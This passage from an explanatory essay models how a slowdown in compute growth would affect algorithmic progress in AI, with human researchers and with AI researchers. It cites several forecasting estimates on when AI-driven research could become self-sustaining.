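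Without growth in compute, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to about 30% of its normal rate, compared with about 17% in the example with computing's share at 0.67. The difference in timing is larger, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a gradual fall, with algorithmic progress averaging about half its normal rate over the first 12 years. They estimate the fourfold delay by combining this slowdown with the loss of growth in training compute.

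They also think labour contributes much less than the growth formula implies, even with α at 0.33. A hundred times as many researchers would multiply research effort by about 4.6 in the formula, but by only 3 in their estimate. If their estimate is right, hiring would be an even worse substitute for chips than the formula suggests.

### If AI systems do the research

All of these calculations would change if AI systems replaced most human researchers. The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how many chips it uses to run them and on how efficient its methods are. Suppose it is proportional to both, and that the lab increases computing for AI researchers and for experiments at the same rate. The growth formula becomes

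growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of compute / (1 − α × λ/β)

With AI researchers, α at 0.33 and λ/β at 0.95, algorithmic progress is 4.6× a year when compute grows 3× a year, and 2.1× when the growth rate of compute halves. With human researchers, the same slowdown reduced it from 2.3× to 1.6×. Progress is faster with AI researchers in both cases, but a hardware slowdown reduces it more, because the lab then has fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. If people no longer contribute much, the lab can't compensate by hiring them.

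The formula no longer applies once α × λ/β reaches 1. Above that point, better methods add enough AI research to keep progress accelerating without new chips, and slower hardware progress would matter much less. Forethought considers this plausible. The simulations in its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* hold compute constant and let AI labour grow in proportion to the quality of AI software.

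With the values above, α × λ/β is 0.31. Ho and Whitfill also estimated λ/β from the number of published papers, and their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1. Multiplying these estimates by labour's share of about a third brings them all below 1. However, the ranges are wide, and the share comes from a time when people did nearly all the research.

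Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same threshold using Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a newer Claude model. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even if it is right, the gain is only about 9% per point.

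At 9%, a 10% improvement in methods would lead to a further improvement of about 6%, then 3 to 4%, and so on until the effect died out. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful, so the latest figure is probably higher. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

The growth formula probably overstates how much AI labour contributes as it becomes plentiful. It gives labour the same share of research effort however many AI researchers there are, so a lab could always make up for missing experiments by running more AI researchers. In the AI Futures Project's model, even unlimited coding labour can raise research effort only 15-fold, and near that limit a lab's rate of algorithmic progress depends increasingly on how many experiments it can run.
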